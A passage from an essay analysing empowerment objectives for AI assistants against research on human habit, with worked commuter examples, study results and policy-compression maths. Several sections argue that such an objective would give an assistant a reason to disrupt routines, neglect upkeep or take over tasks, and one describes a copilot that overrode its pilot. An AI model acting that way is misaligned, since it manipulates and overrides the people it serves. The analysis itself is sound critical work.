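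One simulated pilot in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiments was closer to a person stuck in a pattern. This "Laggy" pilot repeated its previous action with probability 0.85. It landed successfully 11.9% of the time alone, 38.4% with an ordinary copilot and 37.3% with a copilot whose reward included the empowerment proxy. The proxy helped the other imperfect pilots, and raised the success rate of one that made random mistakes from 8.5% to 30.7%. But Laggy is a poor model of habit, because it repeats its last move regardless of the situation, while a habit responds to a cue. The proxy also ignores how the pilot behaves, so it could not have rewarded the copilot for making Laggy less repetitive.

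### Takeover

When the rider reaches the office, she does the same four things every day. She logs her hours, clears the overnight notices, copies yesterday's figures into a spreadsheet and prints the schedule. Then she decides which of four projects to work on, and each is equally likely. The four steps carry 0 bits and the decision carries 2. If the assistant discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, the whole sequence is worth

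$$0.9^4 \times 2 = 1.31 \text{ bits}$$

If the assistant finishes the four steps before she sits down, the decision comes first and is worth the full 2 bits. She has the same choice as before, and the 0.69-bit gain comes entirely from having it sooner.

This gain depends on how heavily the assistant discounts future steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would be only 0.08 bits. The gain also depends on how she uses the freed time. If she filled the four free steps with decisions as open as the first, all five decisions together would be worth 8.2 bits. If she filled them with a new routine, she would gain nothing further, and the assistant would have the same reason to take over that routine too.

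The assistant can take over only the steps of a routine that it is able to perform. It can copy figures for a person, for example, but it cannot ride the bus for her. Taking over steps also raises the empowerment score only if the person has an open decision later. If her entire day is predictable, doing the steps faster adds nothing to the score, and only disrupting the routine would raise it. The objective is therefore most likely to favor disruption for people with the most regular lives.

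Even at the rider's desk, disrupting the routine can add as many bits as doing all four steps for her. This would happen if the assistant could get her to do something different at the first step on about 18% of days, in a way that made a lasting difference.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues trained their programming assistant to take over predictable text. They used 4,138 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, each with one attempted solution. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the solutions in place of a human programmer. The training procedure cuts each program at a random point and asks another language model how probable the text after the cut was. It then selects the longest continuation that meets this condition:

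$$P(x_1, \dots, x_i \mid c) > 2^{-\eta}$$

Here *c* is the code before the cut, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>i</sub>* are the next *i* tokens (words or fragments of words), and *P* is the probability that the second model assigns to them. The assistant learns to write the selected continuation and then stop. The second model is given the code so far but not the problem, so a line counts as predictable only if someone could guess it without knowing the task.

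The threshold η sets how much the assistant may write before it hands back control. In the simulations η was 0.32, which requires a continuation to have a probability of about 80%. In the study with people it was 4, which allows any continuation above 1 in 16. Ellis and colleagues say their assistant "completes the obvious and no more", but 4 bits is the uncertainty of a choice among 16 equally likely continuations. Applied to the rider's mornings, a threshold of 0.32 would let an assistant book seven bus trips in a row before it stopped to ask, and a threshold of 4 would let it book 91.

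Text to which a model assigns high probability has low entropy, and therefore a low upper bound on effective empowerment. But the training procedure only teaches the assistant to reproduce what the programmer wrote. It doesn't measure how much influence the programmer has afterward or reward the assistant for making the programmer less predictable. An assistant trained this way cannot learn that disrupting the programmer's routine could raise the score, so its good behavior is weak evidence of how an assistant free to raise the score by any means would behave.

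In the simulated tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems. At each turn it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to 10 tokens itself. The table shows the share of problems solved, with standard errors of one to two percentage points.

| Assistant model | Simulated programmer | Trained to empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
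| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method did best in every comparison, though in one row the difference is within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a baseline that learned from continuations without the probability rule. Only one pairing of models improved by that much over the version of that baseline trained on 20-token continuations. The average improvement across the three assistants was about 117% with the Gemma programmer and 98% with the Llama programmer.

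The Llama programmer also accepted a larger share of suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens (54% to 60%) than from the empowerment assistant (32% to 49%). Ellis and colleagues think short suggestions are easier to accept, and point out that accepting them did not lead to more correct programs.

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. The comparison assistant was the same Llama model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

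| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also rated the empowerment assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but that difference was not statistically significant.

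These figures support an assistant that holds back at least as much as one that takes over. Participants preferred the empowerment assistant, which did less for them. On average, they accepted about 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other assistant, and the empowerment assistant's suggestions were about half as long. The study did not include an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions without the probability rule, so it cannot separate the effect of stopping at decisions from the effect of interrupting less.

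Daily life differs from this study in ways that matter for routines. The participants saw every suggestion and could ignore it, whereas a commuter may not notice that an assistant has renewed her pass or answered her mail. The participants also wrote code only as a means of solving a problem. The sessions were too short to show whether anyone lost a skill or missed doing the work. Ellis and colleagues still expect the approach to extend to assistants that infer when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically. Such actions would make up most of the rider's morning.

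### When taking over a routine helps

Defenders of takeover can say that it frees people for choices that matter. Ellis and colleagues make this argument for programmers, who can concentrate on the design of a program while the assistant writes the boilerplate. The argument also applies to the rider's spreadsheet. If she copies the figures only because someone has to, she loses nothing when the assistant does it, and she still makes the decision about her projects. This removes some of the worry about the low score, because the assistant can use the score to find chores to take over and has no need to change her behavior.

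The argument depends on the predictable steps being a burden to the person. Ellis and colleagues build that assumption into one of their measures of success, which lowers the score for every token the programmer reads and lowers it five times as much for every token the programmer writes. This is sensible for someone who wants a working program, but it gives the wrong answer for someone who is writing the program to learn how.

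Beginners often learn by writing the boilerplate themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support human agency, includes cases in which a student asks for guidance without the answer. A model scores well if it helps without giving the answer away. *HumanAgencyBench* cites concerns that people who hand cognitive tasks to language models will become less capable. A person who regularly uses a practiced skill is predictable while doing so, so effective empowerment gives no credit for the practice. It counts the loss of the skill only if that loss later reduces the information her actions carry.

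Taking over a routine also fails when the person values doing it themselves. A man who makes his wife's coffee every morning is entirely predictable, but a machine that had it ready before he got up would save him time and take away something he does for her. Du and colleagues describe a person in a corridor full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end, and they say either may be appropriate, depending on the context. Someone who walks the same corridor every day for exercise does not want to be carried, but the score would favor carrying them if they had an open decision to make at the other end.

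Short-term approval does not show which routines people would be glad to lose. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimizing a system for short-term satisfaction may encourage behavior that undermines people's long-term empowerment. A preference after two 15-minute sessions is evidence of short-term satisfaction. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant with their objective to teach people useful skills, but they concede that discouraging dependence on it would require an extra adjustment.

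### Neglect

A routine needs upkeep. The rider's depends on a valid bus pass, coffee in the cupboard and an alarm that goes off at the usual time. If she always takes the bus, her choice of route scores 0 whether or not the pass is valid, so renewing it does not raise that score. An assistant with other uses for its time or money would then have reason to neglect the renewal.

The effect of a lapsed pass depends on how she responds. If she cycles every day instead, the score stays at 0. If she improvises, using the three remaining routes equally often, it rises to 1.58 bits, and failing to renew the pass has the same effect as disruption. If she cannot get to work at all, she loses the open decision about her projects, and her score falls. The assistant therefore has a reason to protect the routine only when it leads to something unpredictable.

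Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an extreme case. A robot must choose between two arrangements. In one, the person can reach any of four goals, but a board of seven switches does not respond. In the other, the switches work, but the robot blocks all four goals. The goals are unrelated to the switches.

When a person is equally likely to have any of the four goals, effective empowerment is 2 bits if she can reach them and 0 if the robot blocks them. But if the four goals are the four ways to work and she always wants the bus, effective empowerment is 0 in both cases, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the one in which she can catch the bus.

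A measure of harm based on the same quantity would not count the loss either. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures harm to bystanders as the drop in mutual information between their actions and future states. Someone who takes the same bus every day already scores 0. If an assistant's actions caused that bus to be cancelled, the measure would register no harm to her, and it would register a benefit if she began to improvise.

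### What capacity empowerment would do instead

Capacity empowerment depends on what the rider could do, so an assistant that maximizes it gains nothing by making her less predictable. The assistant also has some reason to renew her pass, because losing the bus would lower her score from 2 bits to 1.58. But a flat tire on the bicycle she rides on 1% of days would lower it by the same amount, so if the assistant had time to fix only one problem, it would have no reason to choose the bus. And if canceling the pass would pay for two new options, such as a scooter and a shared car, her score would rise to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits even if she never used either.

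Cues have no value under capacity empowerment. Moving the coffee machine to another room leaves every option open, even if it disrupts a half-asleep person's morning routine. An assistant with this objective can therefore neglect a routine or damage it by accident, but the objective gives it no reason to disrupt the routine on purpose.

In the example of the switches, an assistant that maximizes capacity would make the wrong choice. It would choose the switches, although the person could then attain none of her goals. Over three steps, a person with working switches can flip one of seven or none at each step, which allows 512 histories, or 9 bits. A person who can reach the goals can attain one of four at one of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

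Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant of this kind would offer people as many options as possible. On their own measure, extra options eventually do harm, because a person who sometimes chooses badly becomes less likely to get the one she wants. They calculate the best number of options as about

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

Here β<sub>h</sub> is how consistently the person picks the better option, and ζ is the exponent that penalizes unreliable options. With both set to 2, the best menu has about six items. Maximizing capacity sets no such limit, so a breakfast screen that used to show one button could end up showing forty. The old option would still be available, but its cue would be hard to notice.

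Heitzig and Potham also argue that an assistant maximizing capacity would have no reason to make binding commitments, because the measure takes no account of what the person expects the assistant to do. A routine relies on such expectations. The rider can get up at the last minute only if she is sure the coffee will be ready at 7:15. They derive these differences from theory and have not tested them.

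A person's own commitments can lower her score too. If the rider sells her bicycle to pay for piano lessons, her capacity for the journey to work falls to 1.58 bits, and an assistant that considered only that journey would count the sale as a loss. If she promises to meet a colleague on the 8:05 every day, her capacity stays at 2 bits because she could still break the promise. Her effective empowerment would fall, however, if keeping it made her more predictable.

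Du and colleagues saw something similar with their proxy for capacity. Landing the spacecraft is a kind of commitment, because it gives up the many other places the craft could still have ended up. They tried weights on the proxy from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and the player could not land.

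## Finding the habits in a person's predictable behavior

An assistant that maximizes goal-attainment power has to estimate how often habit would override the person's wishes. Most of its evidence will be the person's past behavior, and regular behavior has many possible causes.

Six commuters might all have taken the 8:05 bus on each of the last 200 workdays for different reasons. One goes out of habit. One has vowed never to drive to work again. One has a shift that starts at nine, and no other bus gets her there on time. One lives too far away to walk and has no bicycle or money for taxis. One has a compulsion and dreads what will happen if she misses this bus. The last compares routes every morning and always picks the bus.

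Their travel logs are identical, and each has an effective empowerment of 0 bits for the choice. They differ in what they would do if something changed, such as the timetable, the price of taxis or what they wanted that morning. If nothing has changed in 200 days, the logs contain almost no evidence of this difference.

### Questionnaires

The Self-Report Habit Index consists of 12 statements about one behavior. According to Ersche and colleagues, the statements cover how often the person does it, how automatic and efficient it is, and how it relates to the person's sense of self. A shorter version, the Self-Report Behavioral Automaticity Index, keeps only the four statements about automaticity. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues adapted these four for an experiment in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). The bus rider would rate how far she agrees that she takes the bus automatically,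 without thinking, without having to consciously remember to, and before she realizes she is doing it.

The short version is probably more useful to an assistant. The log already shows how often a commuter takes the bus, and if she takes it to keep a vow, she might well agree that taking the bus reflects who she is. She would be less likely to agree that she boards it before she realizes she is doing so.

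Both versions depend on people noticing their own habits. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* (2021) warns that people may be unable to report accurately on processes outside their awareness. Since people tend to explain their habits by their goals, the habitual rider may sincerely report that she chooses to take the bus each morning. The review also criticizes the standard statements for leaving out the cue and proposes naming it in each one, for example "Taking the bus when I leave the house is something I do automatically."

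The Creature of Habit Scale gives separate scores for a person's general tendencies toward routine and automaticity, instead of measuring a single behavior. People with high routine scores tended to seek new sensations less, and people with high automaticity scores tended to report less commitment to finishing what they start. The routine score might help an assistant predict whether the rider would mind a change, but neither score shows whether she takes the bus out of habit.

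### Diaries and phone prompts

The earlier figure of about 43% for regularly repeated actions comes from *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002). In one study, 70 students recorded a single activity at each hourly chime of a watch for a day, and 35% of the activities counted as habits. In the other, 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime for two days, and 43% counted as habits. *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) gives a similar figure of about 45% for student and community samples.

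Regularity was the only test, so all six commuters would count as having a habit.

The students also recorded their thoughts, which provide a partial check. During habitual activities, they were thinking about something unrelated 60% of the time in the smaller study and 51% in the larger one, compared with 29% and 36% during other activities. The difference remained when Wood and colleagues looked only at watching television and driving, which suggests it was not just because habits tend to be easy. Students were thinking about something else 64% of the time when these activities were habitual and 46% when they were not.

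Multiplying the shares suggests that about a fifth of what the students did was both regular and absent-minded (0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 in one study and 0.43 × 0.51 = 0.22 in the other). This probably underestimates how much was habit, because the researchers counted any related thought as attention to the activity. Someone who thought about how good the bread was while eating, for example, did not count as absent-minded.

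The share of habits also varied by activity: 88% for washing and dressing, 58% for travel, 32% for schoolwork and 21% for cleaning. An assistant could use these figures as a first guess about a new user, but they mostly measure regularity, which the assistant can already see in the log.

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked about habit more directly, prompting 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, people reported what they were doing, to what extent they had started it out of habit and were carrying it out by habit, and whether they intended to do it. People started 65% of the behaviors out of habit and carried out 88% by habit, and 76% matched their intentions.

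For an assistant estimating slips, the 65% of actions started by habit matters more than the 88% carried out by habit. Habit can override the rider's wishes if it sends her to the bus stop on a morning when she meant to cycle, but not if she decides to take the bus and then walks to the stop on autopilot. An action often started by habit may still be carried out less habitually. People started exercise out of habit more often than other kinds of action, but they carried it out less habitually. Actions started by habit can also still take thought. *Some habits are more work than others* found that people relied more on deliberate strategies to keep themselves on track as a behavior became more complex, even when habit had started it.

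A press release, the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), adds that 46% of behaviors were started by habit and in line with intention. That leaves 19% that habit started without a matching intention, 30% that people intended without habit starting them, and 5% with neither. About 71% of the behaviors that habit started therefore matched an intention, compared with 86% of the rest. The headline's contrast between autopilot and choice is misleading, because most habitual behavior was also intended. Some of the 19% may have had no intention behind them, so that figure is not a rate of slips.

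All these figures are self-reports, and prompts have an additional problem. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* points out that reporting on an unreflective act requires the person to stop and reflect on it.

### Testing whether people persist when the result is worthless

Researchers first developed the outcome devaluation test with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then either lets the rat eat its fill or makes the food nauseating, and returns the rat to the lever. No food arrives during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new by pressing. After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want. After extensive training, they keep pressing, which researchers classify as a habit.

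De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect of training in people.

| What people learned | People | Training compared | How the result lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenter disconnected one shock device |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
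| Press a key to win coins on a screen | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Some coins began to cost points |
| Press a key for chocolate or corn chips | 64 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a key for chocolate or popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

None of the experiments provided good evidence that longer training made people less flexible. In the corn-chip experiment, people with three days of training pressed the keys about 8,600 times on average, compared with 1,900 for the others, but cut back just as much on the snack they no longer wanted.

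De Wit and colleagues think the training may have been too short. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, though the times ranged from 18 to 254 days. Habits formed over a few days in a laboratory may also be weaker than everyday ones. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes research in which if-then plans broke an association that people had practiced for five days, but did not break smoking habits.

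Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, the ability to act on what one knows about a result and whether one wants it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding more than others do. In one study that de Wit and colleagues cite, the patients' persistent responding depended on how well they knew which response led to which result, not on how well they had learned which response went with which cue. That suggests weak goal-directed control more than strong habits. A vow could also look like a habit in this test, because someone who has promised not to drive may take the bus even on a day when it does her no good.

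The test can also miss habits that people hold back. In *Do habits always override intentions?*, people with stronger snacking habits ate more snacks and people who intended to avoid snacks ate fewer, but the effect of intention did not depend on the strength of the habit. The paper suggests that people who had the habit but intended to avoid snacks sometimes gave in and sometimes stopped themselves.

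### Slips in the laboratory and at the front door

Slips-of-action tasks add time pressure, which makes it harder to hold back a practiced response. Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, had people open boxes on a screen by pressing a left or right key. Each box had one fruit on the outside and another inside that was worth points. Later, some of the fruits inside began to cost points, and people had one second to respond or hold back. They responded to 81% of the boxes still worth opening and 31% of those that now cost points.

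Not all of these errors came from habit. In a comparison test, the researchers marked the boxes as worthless, so nobody had to remember what was inside. People still responded to 18% of them.

The researchers compared this task with a habit they had set up at people's own front doors. For three or six weeks, 38 people kept a colored cover on their house key and a different-colored cover on a dummy key beside it. They then swapped the covers for four days. They filled in a short diary each time they came home during the swap and at the start and end of the learning period. They recorded whether they had reached for the wrong key, how much time and effort it took to find the right one, and whether they were thinking about the keys.

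By the end of the learning period, people paid less attention to choosing the key. After the swap, they made more mistakes and needed more time and effort, as one would expect if they had formed a habit. The results did not differ significantly between three and six weeks of practice.

The laboratory score had no significant correlation with the combined measure of time, effort and mistakes after the covers were swapped. If both tests measured a general tendency toward habit, the people who slipped most in the laboratory should also have had the most trouble with the swapped covers. The laboratory score was related only to attention. People who did worse in the laboratory showed a larger increase in attention to their keys after the swap (a correlation of −0.39).

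Linnebank and colleagues suggest that the laboratory task mainly measures goal-directed control, because its brief training leaves little time for habits to form. People with weaker control would then have to concentrate harder when the covers changed. The team proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and with only 38 people the study could have missed a modest correlation.

Newer tasks have had more success in producing habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone app and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the app were more likely to remain flexible, even though they had practiced more. An assistant therefore cannot assume that the actions a person repeats most are the most habitual.

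In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues (2025) trained 31 people for two days on a repeating sequence of 12 finger presses. When the researchers left out a step, people increasingly pressed the missing key anyway. This resembles carrying out an action by habit more than deciding to start it. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses within about an hour but does not compare its task with everyday habits.

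### Regularity in activity logs

A household assistant is unlikely to run these tests, but it can calculate entropy from a log of where someone goes and what they do. Some researchers would accept that entropy as a measure of habit. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* defines a habitual behavior by how regularly a person does it when it is possible. By this definition, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the lights every time one leaves a room. The assistant would need to know when the person had the opportunity to act, and even then it would classify all six commuters as habitual.

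Regularity is weaker evidence of a habit if habits must also be automatic. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* describes a study that used phone prompts to measure how stable the settings of people's physical activity were. Stability was associated with how active people were, but not with how habitual they said their activity was. People whose settings were stable may have been choosing deliberately each time.

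Entropy also depends on what the log includes, so a log that omits the cue can hide a habit. A man who snacks only when he watches television may look unpredictable if the assistant logs only his snacks, but predictable once it also logs the television. However, the log would look the same if he had made a rule to save his snacks for television evenings.

### What an assistant could infer

This uncertainty matters most for goal-attainment power, because only that measure distinguishes an obstructive routine from a harmless one. In the earlier example with four routes, an assistant that mistook a free choice for a habit that overrides the person's choice 20% of the time would expect to gain 0.45 bits by weakening a habit that did not exist. If it mistook a lack of alternatives for a free choice, it would see no reason to help someone who was stuck.

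Correcting these mistakes from the log would be very slow. Suppose the rider wants to cycle on 2% of workdays, about five days a year, and slips on 20% of those days. She would slip about once a year, with a 33% chance of no slips in a given year. When she did slip, the assistant would also have to know that she had meant to cycle.

Because the measures agree only weakly, it is risky to fill this gap with a single questionnaire or test score. A high automaticity score for the bus would not show how often she slips, and a poor score on a laboratory task might be unrelated to the bus. Rebar and colleagues' figures suggest starting from the assumption that habit triggers many everyday actions and that the person also intends most of these. This favors leaving a routine alone until there is evidence that it gets in the person's way.

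Like the swapped key covers, everyday changes can provide that evidence. If the bus stop moves and the rider walks to the old one, she probably has a habit. The assistant could wait for such changes and ask her about them afterward. If it caused them itself, it would be disrupting her routine to find out whether she has a habit.

Distress may help identify a compulsion. The obsessive-compulsive questionnaire that Ersche and colleagues gave their participants measures how much people's symptoms bother or distress them. The table below applies this and the other distinctions to the commuters. Its entries are inferences from the definitions and experiments above, and real cases will often be mixed.

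| Why she takes the bus | She wakes up in another city | Her office is closed | A better route opens | How she explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Has to think about how to travel | May set off anyway, then turn back | May keep taking the bus until she stops to think | Did it without thinking, or gives a reason she no longer acts on |
| Rule or vow | Looks for a bus there too | Stays at home | Keeps to the bus if the new route breaks her rule | States the rule |
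| Compulsion | May be distressed at missing her usual bus | May go although she knows it is pointless | Finds it distressing to switch | May wish she could stop |
| No alternative, or a fixed shift | Takes whatever gets her there on time | Stays at home | Switches if it is affordable and fits her shift | Names the constraint |
| Fresh decision each day | Compares the local options | Stays at home | Switches if it suits her better | Describes what she compared |

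## The mental effort a habit saves

William James claimed in 1890 that habit frees the mind for other work. If he was right, an assistant that disrupts the rider's bus trip takes up attention she could have used elsewhere, a loss that effective empowerment does not measure. Supporting his claim requires evidence that habitual acts take less effort than deliberate ones and that people put the spare effort to good use.

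Laborde, Kauschke and colleagues (2020), in *Performance Habits*, rely on the idea that habits save mental effort when they list eight areas of life, from sleep to creativity, where forming habits might improve people's performance. It is an opinion paper without new data, and they call for research into whether a habit serves people better than repeating the same action without one.

### What practice saves

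Practice saves time. In the finger-pressing experiment by Grundmann and colleagues, people responded to both a repeating sequence and random positions. Comparing the two separates learning the sequence from getting used to the task. From the first day to the second, responses became 93 milliseconds faster on the sequence but only 29 faster on the random trials. People made errors on 5.5% of sequence trials and 8.3% of random ones. Only six of the 31 participants could reproduce the whole sequence afterward, so most got faster without fully knowing what they had learned.

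A faster response does not necessarily leave attention to spare. When experimenters give people a second task to do while making choices, people plan less and rely more on what has worked before, which suggests that planning needs attention that the second task uses up. A more direct test of James's claim would be to give people a second task during the same everyday act before and after the act became a habit.

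The diary studies by Wood and colleagues are closer to daily life. They found that students' minds wandered more during habitual activities. Habits seem to leave attention free, but the diaries do not show that people use it well. A commuter on the 8:05 could be solving a work problem or replaying an argument.

### Planning, stored values and repetition

Researchers have used computational models to try to explain where the saving comes from. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan start from evidence that the brain has several systems for choosing actions. One of them plans by working out what each action would lead to, as the rider would if she thought through the timetable, the forecast and the traffic. Planning makes good use of experience, because a single new fact can change the choice at once,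 but the rider has to repeat the work every morning.

The other system keeps one number for each action, a running average of how well it has turned out, and picks the action with the highest number. This is much simpler, but it adapts slowly. Suppose a rider's stored value is 0.8 for the bus and 0.5 for the next-best route. The bus service then gets worse, so each trip is worth only 0.3, and after each trip she moves the stored value for the bus a tenth of the way toward the new result. That value would fall below 0.5 only after nine bad trips, whereas a planner who read the new timetable would switch on the first morning.

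Daw and colleagues propose that the brain gives control to whichever system is likely to be more accurate. When the rider is new to the city, her stored values come from only a few trips, so planning is more accurate. After 200 trips the stored values are reliable, while a plan with many steps can still go wrong at any of them, so she stops planning.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) point out in *Habits without Values* that a habit in the traditional sense involves no evaluation of the outcome, whereas a stored value is still a prediction of how good the outcome will be. In their model, taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again. In a simple version, each bus ride moves the habit's strength 1% of the remaining distance toward its maximum of 1, so 200 rides bring it from 0 to 0.87. This would happen even if the rider took the bus only because her bicycle was broken,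 and disliked every trip.

In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues count James among the early writers who thought that habits form through repetition, whether or not the action brings a reward. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the law of exercise and distinguished it from his better-known law of effect, under which people repeat what has brought them a reward.

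*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea that repetition forms habits by varying how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. The more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger the habit was in the later test. These habits were largely unrelated to measures based on value.

According to the theory of policy compression, people have reason to favor frequent actions because doing the same thing everywhere takes less information than doing something different in each situation. Repetition alone does not explain why a habit would save effort, since looking up how often you have done something is no easier than looking up how well it went, and how well it went is more useful to know.

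### Policy compression

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, suggest that people trade reward against policy complexity. Policy complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions, that is, how much a person's action depends on the situation:

$$I(S;A) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)}$$

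*S* is now the situation in which the person acts, rather than the later situation. Her policy is π(*a* | *s*), and *P(a)* is how often she takes action *a* overall. If she does the same thing in every situation, π(*a* | *s*) equals *P(a)* and the complexity is 0. If she takes a different action in each of four equally common situations, the complexity is 2 bits.

Suppose each bit costs her an amount *c*, in the same units as the value *Q(s,a)* of taking action *a* in situation *s*. The best policy then maximizes average value minus the cost of complexity:

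$$\sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) - c\, I(S;A)$$

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each probability π(*a* | *s*), while keeping the probabilities in each situation adding up to 1. Changing π(*a* | *s*) also changes the overall frequency *P(a)*, but the extra term this creates cancels with another. The result, for every action she sometimes takes, is

$$Q(s,a) - c \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a)} = k(s)$$

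where *k(s)* is the same for all actions in that situation. Rearranging gives the rule:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{P(a)\, 2^{Q(s,a)/c}}{Z(s)}$$

*Z(s)* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lai and Gershman write the rule with natural logarithms, as π(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp[β*Q(s,a)* + log *P(a)*], where β equals 0.69/*c*. In either form, an action's probability is proportional to its overall frequency times the exponential of its scaled value.

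When each bit of information takes little effort to process, the exponential dominates and the person takes the best action in each situation. As each bit takes more effort, or her capacity shrinks, the exponential approaches 1 for every action. Her choices then depend only on how often she takes each action overall, so she does what she usually does, whatever the situation.

The overall frequencies and the policy depend on each other. To solve for both, you start with a guess at the frequencies, calculate the policy, recalculate the frequencies and repeat until they stop changing.

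### Whether to check the weather

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to face a dry or a wet day. The bus is worth 0.8 on either, and the bicycle is worth 1.0 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. If she checks the weather and always takes the better option, she averages 0.9 at a complexity of 1 bit. If she always takes the bus, she averages 0.8 at 0 bits. The habit is therefore the better of these two policies if the effort of checking is as bad for her as losing more than 0.1.

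She can also attend only partly to the weather. If the effort of processing each bit of information is valued at exactly 0.1, the other two policies are each worth 0.8 after subtracting effort. Under the compression rule, she would cycle on 67% of dry days and almost never on wet ones, which is worth 0.82 after subtracting effort. The table gives the best policy for several values of effort per bit.

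| Cost per bit | Dry days she cycles | Wet days she cycles | Policy complexity | Average value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 93% | under 0.1% | 0.82 bits | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 67% | 0.2% | 0.45 bits | 0.87 |
| 0.15 | 36% | 0.6% | 0.19 bits | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.03 bits | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 0.80 |

Once the penalty per bit exceeds about 0.21, she always takes the bus. She loses only 0.2 by taking it on a dry day, and the penalty for the attention needed to avoid that loss would outweigh the benefit. An observer who saw her waiting at the stop on a sunny morning might still think she had made a mistake.

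### Why effective empowerment counts the saving as a deficit

Policy complexity measures how well you can predict a person's action from her situation, and effective empowerment measures how well you can predict what happens next from her action. Both are 0 for someone who always takes the bus. Her policy complexity of 0 saves her mental effort, but an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would try to raise her empowerment score above 0.

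The two quantities are connected through the entropy of her actions:

$$H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A \mid S)$$

The overall variety of her actions, *H(A)*, is the sum of two parts. The situation explains the first part, which is policy complexity. The second part remains unpredictable even to someone who knows the situation, and it is the ceiling on effective empowerment derived earlier. For a given variety of action, this ceiling falls as she fits her behavior more closely to the situation.

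The next table compares four commuters with the same two options. We assume that the assistant also knows the weather, and that the bus and the bicycle put the commuter in different places when the assistant checks.

| Commuter | Policy complexity | Effective empowerment | Average value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the bus | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.80 |
| Always takes the better option for the weather | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.90 |
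| Cycles on 67% of dry days and 0.2% of wet ones | 0.45 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.87 |
| Tosses a coin every morning | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.65 |

The commuter who tosses a coin has the highest effective empowerment, even though their commute is the worst. Someone who set a disconnected light switch according to the weather would have a policy complexity of 1 bit but no influence.

Lai and Gershman cite empowerment as a limitation of their theory. They assume that people always prefer simpler policies, other things being equal, but some evidence suggests that people prefer more complex ones in certain situations, such as games without an explicit reward. They equate this with a preference for empowerment, because someone with a complex policy has more control over the environment. That reasoning fits capacity empowerment better than effective empowerment, since responding differently to different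 situations is useful only if the options are real.

### Whether people simplify their policies

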